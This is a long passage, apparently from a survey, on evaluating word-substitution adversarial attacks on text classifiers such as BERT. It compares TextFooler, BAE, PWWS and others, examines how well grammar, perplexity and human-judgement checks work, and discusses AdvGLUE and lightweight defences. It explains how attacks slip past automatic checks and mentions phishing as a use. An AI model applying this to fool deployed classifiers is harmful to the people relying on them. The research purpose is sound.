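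Both sentences have a wrong verb form after "to", the error whose count rose from 2 to 123 in the earlier study. LanguageTool has a rule for this error but evidently misses some cases, perhaps because "hires" can also be a noun. The count of 123 is therefore probably too low, as are the shares of 50% and 32%. False alarms could inflate these figures, though comparing each text with its original removes many of them.

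An attack that uses LanguageTool as a constraint tends to produce errors that the checker misses, because the search discards versions with errors that it detects. Strict similarity thresholds already favour inflected forms, which are the changes that LanguageTool handles badly. This may partly explain why removing the grammar check from TFAdjusted raised its success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

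A claim about grammatical errors should also name the checker. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks*, present an attack that gives BERT the original sentence and a copy with one word hidden. They report that their attack on BERT increases grammatical errors by 1.9% on SNLI, compared with 9.7% for TextFooler, but they don't name the program that counted the errors. They also write that the attack reduces the error rate by at least 30%, but their figures for BERT on IMDB, 0.38% against TextFooler's 0.5%, give a reduction of 24%.

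### Perplexity

A language model can assess a text without any rules of grammar, by how well it predicts the words. Let $p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$ be the probability that the model gives to word $i$ after the words before it. The perplexity of a text of $n$ words is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

This is the same as multiplying the $n$ probabilities, taking the $n$th root and inverting the result. A perplexity of 15 means that, on average, the model's prediction at each position was as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely words.

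Suppose that a model gives the four words of "the film was good" the probabilities 0.1, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.05. The logarithms are −2.30, −3.91, −1.61 and −3.00. Their average is −2.70, so the perplexity is $e^{2.70}$, or about 15. The table shows what happens when an attack replaces the last word.

| Text | Probability of the last word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| the film was good | 0.05 | 15.0 |
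| the film was bad | 0.04 | 15.8 |
| the film was gud | 0.00001 | 125.7 |

A maximum perplexity of 30 would accept "bad", which reverses the verdict, and reject "gud", which any reader would understand. (Real models split unfamiliar words into pieces and calculate a probability for each piece, so the numbers would differ.)

One bad word affects perplexity less as the text gets longer. If the other probabilities stay the same, replacing a word of probability $p$ with one of probability $p'$ multiplies the perplexity by $(p/p')^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of words. For "gud" the ratio $p/p'$ is 5,000, which multiplies the perplexity by 8.4 in a four-word text but raises it by only 4% in a 215-word IMDB review. As with sentence encoders, the remedy is to score only a window around the change. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) does this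 in a rebuilt version of the genetic attack, calculating perplexity from five words before the replacement to five words after it. In an 11-word window, "gud" would more than double the perplexity.

That version also replaced the attack's original language model with GPT-2 to make the attack run faster. Perplexities from different models are not comparable, because each model has its own vocabulary and training data. A paper should therefore report the model, the window and the perplexity of the unchanged texts. Without the perplexity of the unchanged texts, a reader can't tell whether a score of 80 is due to damage from the attack or to heavy slang in the original reviews.

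Attacks use language models in different ways. The genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* ranks the eight candidates and keeps four, even if all eight read badly. Chiang and Lee list this ranking as a perplexity constraint, although it sets no limit on perplexity. The faster variant rejects a candidate if the new word's probability falls too far below the original word's. This is stricter, but if the writer chose an unlikely word, an equally unlikely replacement can pass.

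### Acceptability classifiers

An acceptability classifier estimates whether a speaker of the language would find a sentence acceptable. Developers train it on labelled examples, so unlike a grammar checker it needs no hand-written rules. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't automatically penalise rare words. Morris and colleagues suggest such models as an automatic test of whether a text looks suspicious. They cite Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, who in 2018 trained sentence encoders to tell real sentences from fake ones as a step towards judging acceptability. They also mention GROVER, a text generator that could recognise its own news articles as machine-written with high accuracy.

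None of the attacks in the table above uses an acceptability classifier, and the TextAttack paper doesn't list one among its constraints. There is little reason to assume GROVER's result would carry over, because GROVER generated the full text of the articles it recognised, whereas an adversarial text is mostly a person's writing with a few words changed. A classifier for this purpose would need training examples from word-replacement attacks, and it might still fail on new attacks.

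An acceptability classifier used as a constraint needs stress tests, just as a similarity model does. Chiang and Lee's verb test works for these classifiers as well as for LanguageTool, and an evaluator could add the errors in Morris and colleagues' table, such as "we wanting" and "a grates".

### Fluent texts with the wrong meaning, and the reverse

The version of Shakespeare's line with "a winter's day" passes all of these checks, since a language model would probably assign it about the same likelihood as "a summer's day". The checks examine the new text by itself or compare its grammar and probability with those of the original, but they don't test whether the two mean the same thing.

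Machine checks of grammar and fluency also accept words with the opposite meaning, which BERT may propose for a hidden word. Maheshwary and colleagues give the example of "hate" for "love" in "I love this movie". Their attack gives BERT the original sentence to prevent such proposals, but they still filter the candidates by word and sentence similarity, and acknowledge that some are not synonyms. In the conclusion of the CLARE paper, Li and colleagues describe the output as "natural, fluent and grammatical", a description that could also fit a sentence with the opposite meaning, such as "I hate this movie".

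Conversely, a misspelling can fail every check and still keep the meaning. A tagger may mislabel "stuipd", a proofreading program will flag it, and a language model will give it a very low probability, but a reader will still understand the insult. Morris and colleagues classify misspelling attacks as meant to preserve meaning but not grammar.

Low perplexity is therefore evidence that a text resembles what the language model saw in training. It makes gibberish less likely and is some evidence that the text sounds natural, though using "gonna" beside "thee" might raise the score only slightly. It is not evidence that the meaning or the correct label survived. A word that preserves the meaning can even score worse than one that changes it, because a precise synonym is often rarer than a common word with a different sense. In the invented example, a rare synonym for "good" with a probability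 of 0.0005 would raise the perplexity to 47, three times the score for "bad". Tightening a perplexity limit without also checking meaning can therefore remove good replacements and keep those that reverse the meaning.

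## Asking human judges whether meaning and naturalness survived

Similarity scores and grammar checks cannot establish that an altered text kept its meaning, so human readers have to judge whether it did. Between 2019 and 2023, at least six teams collected such judgements on TextFooler's output, and their results seem to contradict each other. In the first study, people found the altered texts nearly always similar to the originals. In a later one, people accepted only about a quarter of the individual word changes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions the researchers asked.

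### A separate question for each requirement

A single rating of "quality" can't separate label preservation, meaning preservation and naturalness, so evaluators need three questions.

| To establish | The judge sees | Question | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| label preservation | the altered text alone, plus the premise in an entailment task | Which label fits this text? | how often judges give unaltered texts their dataset label |
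| meaning preservation | both versions, with the changes highlighted | Do the changes preserve the original meaning? | pairs with an obvious answer |
| naturalness | altered and unaltered texts in random order | Is this text real or computer-altered? | how often judges suspect unaltered texts |

Judges answering the first and third questions should not have seen the original, because they may remember its verdict or wording. Dyrmishi and colleagues removed the originals of the altered reviews from their pool of unaltered ones, so no participant labelled two versions of the same review.

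If human judges can choose only between two labels, they will give a nonsensical text its original label about half the time just by guessing. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, added a "cannot tell" option, which separates unclear texts from those whose sentiment has reversed.

### Why judges should not rate similarity

Many early studies asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar because they share nearly all their words, even if the meaning has changed, as with "the film was good" and "the film was bad". Amazon's crowdsourcing marketplace, Mechanical Turk, supplied a ready-made "Semantic Similarity" form with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". This form would favour any attack that replaces a few words.

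Morris and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." They showed the two versions side by side in random order and highlighted the differing characters. They used the same five-point scale as when tuning TFAdjusted, where 4 means "agree".

Judges can misunderstand even a question that asks directly about meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. In the first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" does. Hauser and colleagues then added an example and a note that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context. Without the trial, they would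 have counted attacks as preserving meaning when the attacks had only preserved fluency.

### Choosing judges and texts

Questions with obvious answers help exclude careless judges. Hauser and colleagues mixed in word pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Xu and colleagues began with a ten-question quiz that they had answered themselves, admitted workers who got at least eight right, and placed another such question on every page. Morris and colleagues selected workers by their record on earlier tasks, but wrote that they would add easy test questions next time.

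Judges also need to know English well enough to answer the question they are asked. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared judges at three levels of proficiency and found no effect on sentiment labels. But native or bilingual speakers said that the attack had added grammatical errors to 45.0% of texts, compared with 31.7% for people with limited proficiency. A study that relies on less fluent readers to judge grammar will probably make the attack look better than it is.

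The texts should be a random sample of the attack's successes. If 90 out of 100 texts keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points, and halving it takes 400 texts. More judgments per text make the verdict on that text more reliable but do little to show how the attack performs on other texts.

Asking several judges about each text is worthwhile because one or two opinions are too unreliable to show whether a particular text kept its meaning. Morris and colleagues collected ten answers per text on a five-point scale, and on average only 5.1 of the ten judges chose the most common answer. If the judges had answered at random, the average would have been about 3.8. Morris and colleagues paid six US cents per answer, and at that rate ten answers on each of 100 texts would cost 60 dollars before fees.

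The same judges, or others recruited in the same way, should also label unaltered texts, so that readers don't attribute every disagreement with the dataset's labels to the attack. In the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave unaltered texts the dataset's sentiment label only 86% and 88.78% of the time, respectively. At those rates, if judges gave 80% of altered texts the dataset's label, more than half of the 20% disagreement would have occurred without the attack.

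### TextFooler's first judges and a retest

Jin and colleagues had two native English speakers complete each task on 100 MR sentences altered to fool an LSTM and 100 SNLI texts altered to fool BERT. The judges were university-educated volunteers who had passed a test batch. Their judgments produced the label agreement mentioned earlier, 92% on MR and 85% on SNLI.

The judges rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered texts from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.22 for the originals to 4.01 for the altered texts on MR, and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. The judges then compared each altered text with its original and called the two similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Jin and colleagues scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, which averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

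An average of 0.91 could mean that 91% of answers were "similar" and 9% "dissimilar", or that 82% were "similar" and 18% "ambiguous". The difference matters to someone who needs every text to be usable. The bigger problem is that the judges were asked about similarity, so one would expect a high score for sentences that share about 85% of their words.

Morris and colleagues retested TextFooler with their question about preserved meaning, using 100 successful adversarial texts from each of three review datasets. It averaged 3.28 out of 5, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". On MR alone it scored 3.37, equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the earlier 0.91. Besides wording the question differently, Morris and colleagues used texts from an attack on BERT and paid crowdworkers to judge them. Careless workers could also have pulled the average towards the middle, but the same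 method gave the stricter TFAdjusted 4.18 on MR, so the workers evidently could recognise changes that preserved the meaning.

The genetic attack averaged 2.70 on IMDB, compared with 3.41 for TextFooler. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler did better because it uses a sentence encoder. The genetic attack may also have scored lower because it changed a much larger share of each review's words (14.7%, according to its own paper, against 6.1% for TextFooler).

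To judge naturalness, workers read a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They gave 1,000 answers for each kind of sentence.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| original texts | 814 | 186 |
| TextFooler's texts | 430 | 570 |

The workers correctly judged whether a text had been altered in 1,384 of 2,000 cases, or 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. They caught 57.0% of the altered texts and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals. Readers cannot work out either rate from accuracy alone, and an attacker would care most about the first. For TFAdjusted, accuracy fell to 58.8%.

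### Fluent texts with the wrong sentiment

Xu and colleagues asked all three kinds of question about one set of Yelp reviews, each up to 50 words long. They compared TextFooler with two white-box attacks, HotFlip and TYC. HotFlip uses gradients to find the word swap that most harms the classifier's performance, while TYC shifts word vectors slightly and then substitutes the nearest real words. Because weaker attacks tend to produce better texts, they adjusted the attacks to similar strength, so that each lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. Each row of the table covers 50 texts.

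| Texts | Natural | Original's sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 72% | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 74% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 48% | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 28% | 33% | 33% | 34% |

TextFooler's altered reviews read as naturally as the originals, but people were more than three times as likely to label them with the opposite sentiment. Xu and colleagues say that such attacks in a way "cheat", because they reverse a review's sentiment and then count the classifier's new answer as an error.

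They also asked whether each altered text was a good paraphrase of its original. For TextFooler, 74% of answers were "yes", more than the 69% of sentiment judgements that matched the original. This is odd, since a good paraphrase of a favourable review should also be favourable. Part of the gap comes from ordinary disagreement about sentiment, which also affects unaltered reviews. People may also be more lenient when they see both versions together, for the same reason that they overrate similarity. For HotFlip and TYC, 81% and 91% of answers were "no".

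HotFlip also preserved sentiment less well when it was allowed fewer changes. Limited to one replacement per review, it lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 92.5%, and people gave the original sentiment in 44% of answers, compared with 57% under a higher limit. An attack that may change only one word probably succeeds mostly on reviews where that word determines the sentiment. Each percentage is based on 50 texts, so the difference between 44% and 57% could be chance, but both are far below the 86% for unaltered reviews.

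### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues had people judge individual word replacements from four attacks on BERT, using AG News articles and short Yelp reviews. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 replacements shown in an 11-word extract with the change highlighted. Workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

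| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Share rated 5 or higher in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS's ratings drop the most when people see the context, as expected, since it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense. BAE has the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks but the lowest ratings. Across all the replacements shown in context, higher similarity scores went with better ratings, but BAE's results show that a high sentence score does not ensure a good rating.

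Hauser and colleagues then estimated how often every replacement in a successful attack preserves the meaning. Let $q$ be the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ the share of altered texts with $i$ replacements. If the replacements are independent, the share of valid texts is

$$\sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}.$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one replacement, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, the share of successful attacks that were valid was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues therefore report that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

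The calculation assumes that replacements are independent, which they admit is not true. They argue that the true share of valid texts is probably lower, because an attack's last replacement tends to be a weaker change than the rest and because several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. But good replacements may also cluster in certain texts, such as those with simple vocabulary. If texts with three replacements had either three good ones or three bad ones, 24% would be valid instead of 1.4%. Showing people the complete altered texts would have avoided the assumption.

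The standard is also much stricter than requiring only that the text keep its true label. One poor replacement makes the whole text invalid, even if it changes a minor detail in a review that is still plainly favourable. The 96% to 99% figure therefore does not show that the classifier was right to change its answer in those cases.

### Can people do better?

Poor results from attack programs could mean that the task itself is nearly impossible. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested this by having people carry out the attack. After three practice tasks, 43 crowdworkers edited IMDB reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier. They could replace words but not add or delete any, and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier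 and showed its new prediction after each change. Participants had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

The crowdworkers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews when they had to follow rules on meaning and grammar. Their success rate had been 86% in a practice task without those rules. On the same 170 reviews, TextFooler succeeded on 99.4%, the particle swarm attack with sememes on 100%, BAE on 43.0% and the faster variant of the genetic attack on 38.2%. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the crowdworkers.

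About three or four other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of each text from 1 to 5. Mozes and colleagues counted an average sentiment rating below 3 as negative and above 3 as positive.

| Who made the changes | Sentiment kept, successful attempts | Sentiment kept, failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| people | 58% | 90% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 100% (one text) |
| genetic attack | 86% | 98% |
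| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| particle swarm | 82% | no failures |

Every attack with enough failures to compare preserved the sentiment less often when it succeeded than when it failed. The difference is largest for the human participants, who had the same instructions in both cases. Many of their successful reviews had really changed sentiment, so the classifier's new label was often correct. Evaluators should therefore sample successful texts, because a sample of everything the participants wrote would have made their changes seem to preserve sentiment much more often.

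These percentages leave out texts with an average of exactly 3 (80 in the whole study). Some may have been clear reviews that an attack made ambiguous, so leaving them out could make the attacks look better.

Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, the human versions did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. People's changes lowered the average naturalness rating by 0.50 and TextFooler's by 0.67. People needed far fewer tries, averaging 10.9 queries per success against TextFooler's 515, though this leaves out the queries used to highlight important words. The study is therefore no evidence that a person's feel for language solves the problem. However, participants averaged almost two hours on the final task, and some may have cared more about flipping the prediction than about following the rules.

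### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 178 through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, altered by nine attacks from the TextAttack library. All the attacks fooled the classifier, which was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

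Each participant completed three parts:

1. They read five altered and five unaltered texts in random order. For each, they chose a sentiment label, answered questions about grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed.
2. They saw four other altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and had to pick exactly that many.
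3. They compared those four texts with their originals and judged whether the changes had added grammar errors or altered the meaning.

Participants gave 71.86% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 88.78% of the unaltered ones. The paper's introduction reports the first result as people assigning 28.14% of altered texts to a different class, but they also did this with 11.22% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for a difference of about 17 percentage points.

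Participants suspected tampering in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. They suspected it in 61.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler, close to the 57.0% that Morris and colleagues had found on MR with different judges. In both studies, people knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. Ordinary readers are not looking for signs of tampering, so they would probably notice it less often.

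The averages hide large differences between attacks. The table below also gives the source of each attack's candidates. Its last column shows the average answer to whether the altered text preserved the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Source of candidates | Original's label | Suspected | Meaning, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
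| Genetic attack, faster variant | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | sememes | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | language model, word hidden | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

(The other two attacks, IGA and Kuleshov, kept the label in 87.5% and 86.8% of cases.)

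TextFooler's texts kept their label almost as often as unaltered texts, and the difference was not statistically significant. BAE's texts kept theirs only slightly more than half the time. The two attacks probably differ because counter-fitting keeps antonyms out of TextFooler's candidate replacements, while BAE's language model can propose them. BERT-Attack, which lets its language model see the original word, fell in between.

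BAE and CLARE were also among the attacks that judges suspected least, so a study that measured only naturalness would have ranked them near the top, even though they were among the worst at preserving meaning.

Participants also found the altered texts less clear, rating them 2.60 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.44 for unaltered texts. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

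When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of the changed words. This is much better than the roughly 23% they would have found by picking words at random, an estimate based on how many texts of each kind they saw. The chance rate rises with the number of words an attack changes.

### Even sampling across sizes of change

To test whether larger changes are easier to notice, Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the altered texts by the share of words changed, in steps of five percentage points up to 40%, and aimed to show people equal numbers from each group. This is a good way to study the effect of size, but because the texts were selected by size, the resulting averages don't describe what the attacks usually produce.

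The answers are skewed towards heavily altered texts. In the first part of the questionnaire, 149 of the 192 answers on TextFooler (78%) were for texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, they changed an average of 16.7% of the words on MR, 13.9% on Yelp and 6.1% on IMDB.

This probably raises the suspicion figures, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were more suspicious of texts with more changed words. It also complicates comparisons between attacks. The faster genetic attack changes at most 20% of the words, which may be one reason people suspected its texts least. The label figures should be less affected, since the researchers found no correlation between the share of changed words and whether people gave the original label. Weighting the answers at each step by how often an attack produces changes of that size would give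 a figure for the attack's normal output.

### A possible reversal in the grammar results

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were more likely to see grammar errors in texts they thought genuine than in texts they thought computer-altered, and conclude that grammar errors do not help to explain suspicion. This surprising result may come from reading the answers backwards. The questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that the grammar was correct, but the paper's table of results seems to treat "yes" as meaning that the text had errors.

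| Answer | Altered texts suspected | Meaning according to the paper | Meaning according to the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 44.6% | has errors | respects grammar |
| no | 73.0% | has no errors | breaks grammar rules |
| not sure | 63.6% | unclear | unclear |

Going by the questionnaire's wording, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered correct, as one would expect.

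Two other odd results fit this reading. CLARE has the highest share of texts that supposedly contain errors (53.8%) but the lowest share in which people said the attack had added errors (16.4%). BERT-Attack is the reverse, with 23.7% and 55.4%. Across the nine attacks, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.8. The columns come from different texts and questions, but there is no obvious reason for attacks that add more errors to produce texts with fewer. The pattern makes sense if the first column is the share of texts with correct grammar.

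The paper also reports that as more words changed, people saw fewer errors but the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. Reversing the answers would remove that conflict too.

This is an inference from the published paper. The form printed there may differ from the one participants saw, or Dyrmishi and colleagues may have recoded the answers correctly before analyzing them. They released the participants' answers, so a recount could settle this. Until then, the study isn't reliable evidence that bad grammar doesn't arouse suspicion. The results on labels, suspicion and meaning come from other questions, so they don't depend on this one.

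### Why the studies disagree

The results for TextFooler show how much depends on the question.

| Study | Text shown | Question | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR sentences | Is it similar to the original? | 0.91 out of 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | film and Yelp reviews | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Hauser and colleagues | 11-word extracts | Does this change preserve the meaning? | 24% of changes accepted |
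| Xu and colleagues | short Yelp reviews | What is the sentiment? | 69% kept, 86% for unaltered texts |
| Mozes and colleagues | whole IMDB reviews | What is the sentiment? | 93% kept |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | reviews of up to 50 words | What is the sentiment? | 85.9% kept, 88.8% for unaltered texts |

One text from the study by Mozes and colleagues shows how a high figure and a low one can both be right. An IMDB reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which switched the classifier's prediction to positive. People who read the whole altered review gave it an average of 1.0 for sentiment, the most negative score possible, and 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness, so it is a valid test of sentiment classification. But anyone asked whether "neatest" preserves the meaning of "dullest" would say no, so the attack failed by the standard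 of Hauser and colleagues.

The three studies that asked about sentiment also got different results from one another, so the question put to judges can't explain all the variation. Text length probably matters. BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of the full IMDB reviews it succeeded on, but only 55.4% of the short texts in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. In a short text, one altered word can remove the only statement of opinion, and many of these texts had a large share of their words changed. The lower figure for TextFooler in the study by Xu and colleagues is harder to explain. They allowed at most seven replacements per review and used texts of about the same length as Dyrmishi and colleagues, but they also let people answer "cannot tell" and had only 50 reviews. That sample size gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, which could account for much of the difference.

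## Correcting the success rate and deciding what it says about the classifier

A reported success rate counts altered texts that people would no longer give the original label. The simplest correction multiplies the reported rate $s$ by the share $v$ of successes that people accept as valid:

$$\text{corrected success rate} = s \times v$$

TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of the MR sentences that BERT had classified correctly, according to Jin and colleagues. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the original label. Multiplying the two rates gives a corrected success rate of about 74%. Of the 745 successes in 1,000 sentences, 640 would still count as successes, and BERT's after-attack accuracy would be 22.0% instead of 11.5%.

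This example illustrates the method but does not provide an estimate. The 86.6% comes from BERT on MR sentences, while the 85.9% comes from DistilBERT on short reviews that the researchers selected from three datasets to cover small and large changes evenly. A real correction requires human labels for a random sample of the successful attacks counted in the reported rate.

### Stricter requirements

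Someone writing a phishing message needs the text to keep its meaning and look unaltered. In the same survey, 85.9% of TextFooler's texts kept their label, and people did not suspect 38.5%. The share that met both requirements is therefore between 24.4% (85.9 + 38.5 − 100) and 38.5%. Multiplying the two percentages would be right only if the two properties were independent. Participants answered both questions about each text, so a recount of their published answers could give the exact share.

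The table applies several requirements to the same reported rate, with the same warning about mixed sources.

| What a success must satisfy | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the attack's own constraints | none | 86.6% |
| people give the original label | 86.6% × 85.9% | 74% |
| people give the original label and suspect nothing | 86.6% × 24.4% to 38.5% | 21% to 33% |
| every replacement preserves the meaning | 86.6% × about 4% | 3% to 4% |
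| strict similarity thresholds and no new grammar errors | a new attack, TFAdjusted | 10.6% |

The 4% is Hauser and colleagues' estimate for TextFooler on other datasets. The last row was measured directly rather than calculated by multiplying by $v$. Morris and colleagues enforced the stricter constraints during the search, so the attack could try another replacement whenever a constraint rejected one. Multiplying by $v$ discards a bad text after the attack has stopped, even if a valid version of the same sentence exists, so it can understate what an attack designed for the stricter requirement would achieve. The 10.6% depends on automatic thresholds, which reject some good changes and let some bad ones through.

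### Allowing for people's errors on unaltered texts

People gave only 88.78% of the unaltered texts in the same survey their dataset label, so 74% is too low as a corrected rate.

Suppose judges give the dataset label to a share $a$ of the texts for which it is still correct, and to a share $b$ of those for which it has become wrong. If $m$ is the share of altered texts that get the dataset label, then

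$$m = va + (1 - v)b, \quad \text{so} \quad v = \frac{m - b}{a - b}.$$

The unaltered texts can be used to measure $a$, which is 0.8878 here, but not $b$. If judges always recognise a changed label, $b$ is 0. If they make mistakes equally often in both directions, $b$ is 0.1122. If the attack has turned the text into nonsense and they have to choose between two labels, they guess, and $b$ is 0.5.

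| Attack | Original label given | $v$ if $b = 0$ | $v$ if $b = 0.1122$ | $v$ if $b = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 64.0% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 62.4% | 57.0% | 13.9% |

The assumption hardly matters for TextFooler, and using the middle column's value changes the 74% in the worked case to 83%. But for BAE, the valid share could be anywhere from 14% to 62%. An evaluator can narrow this range by measuring $b$ directly, mixing in nonsense texts and texts whose sentiment a person has deliberately reversed.

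The unaltered texts should be ones that the classifier got right, since the success rate covers only those. The correction also increases sampling error. TextFooler's 85.9% comes from 192 answers, so its margin of error is about five percentage points, and dividing by $a - b$ widens it to more than six.

### How AdvGLUE filtered automatic attacks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, made human checking part of building a benchmark. Their dataset, AdvGLUE, covers sentiment (SST-2), three entailment tasks and a task that asks whether two questions mean the same. They attacked three classifiers, namely BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, then filtered the results:

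1. A text made to fool one of the three classifiers also had to fool the other two.
2. A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, they kept the texts with the highest BERTScore similarity to the original.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining text. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original.

To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. The table gives the success rates before and after filtering, averaged over the three classifiers.

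| Attack | SST-2 before | SST-2 after | MultiNLI before | MultiNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| Particle swarm with sememes | 89.1% | 8.3% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% |

The abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of the examples to changed meanings and misled annotators. That overstates the share lost to human judgment, because the first two filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. Neither filter tests validity, since a text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still be a valid adversarial example, and so can one with a fifth of its words changed.

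Wang and colleagues report that, of the texts people did read, 30% to 40% failed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. If both shares refer to all the texts people read, 50% to 70% of them failed. This figure is more useful for judging validity, but it needs two qualifications.

Requiring each text to fool all three classifiers may have favored invalid texts, because any good classifier should change its answer when a review's sentiment has really reversed. The voting rule would also reject some unaltered texts. On SNLI, individual annotators matched the majority label 89% of the time. If each annotator independently chose the dataset's label at that rate, at least four out of five would choose it on only 90% of unaltered texts. The published filter rates don't account for these rejections.

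TextBugger lost the fewest texts on MultiNLI. Even before filtering, its annotators agreed with each other more than TextFooler's did, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.50 on SST-2 compared with 0.20. (Fleiss kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement.) One would expect this if people can usually recover a misspelled word but have to work out the intended meaning of an odd synonym.

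AdvGLUE is hard even for classifiers that weren't used to build it. ELECTRA's average score is 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE, and the best model, DeBERTa, drops from 92.67 to 60.86. Strong classifiers therefore misclassify some texts that people label consistently. But these scores don't show how often an attack succeeds on an ordinary text, because the word-replacement part of AdvGLUE contains only texts that had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa. About a third of the test set comes instead from people who wrote difficult examples or from rules that append distractions such as random web links.

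### The case that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues conclude from their human ratings that BERT is far more robust than attack researchers claim. They also argue that defences requiring little computation stop most of the attacks anyway.

They noticed that attacks rely on rare words. On Yelp, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 4,240 times in the training data, while the replacements appeared a median of 19 times. The replacements also tended to be more typical of a wrong class. On AG News, 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in articles with the correct label, compared with 25% of the replacements. It is easy to mislead a classifier with words that were rare in its training data and appeared mostly under another label.

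Their first defence, data augmentation, exposes the classifier to such words during training. It copies each training text and replaces the 40% of words that most influence the prediction with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, preferring more distant ones. The classifier then trains on both the original and the altered copy. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't require running an attack.

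The second defence, post-processing, works when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, excluding common function words, and adds up the classifier's scores for the eight copies. If an attack depends on a few carefully chosen words, random replacement is likely to remove some of them.

| TextFooler's success rate | AG News | Yelp |
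|---|---|---|
| no defence | 85.0% | 90.5% |
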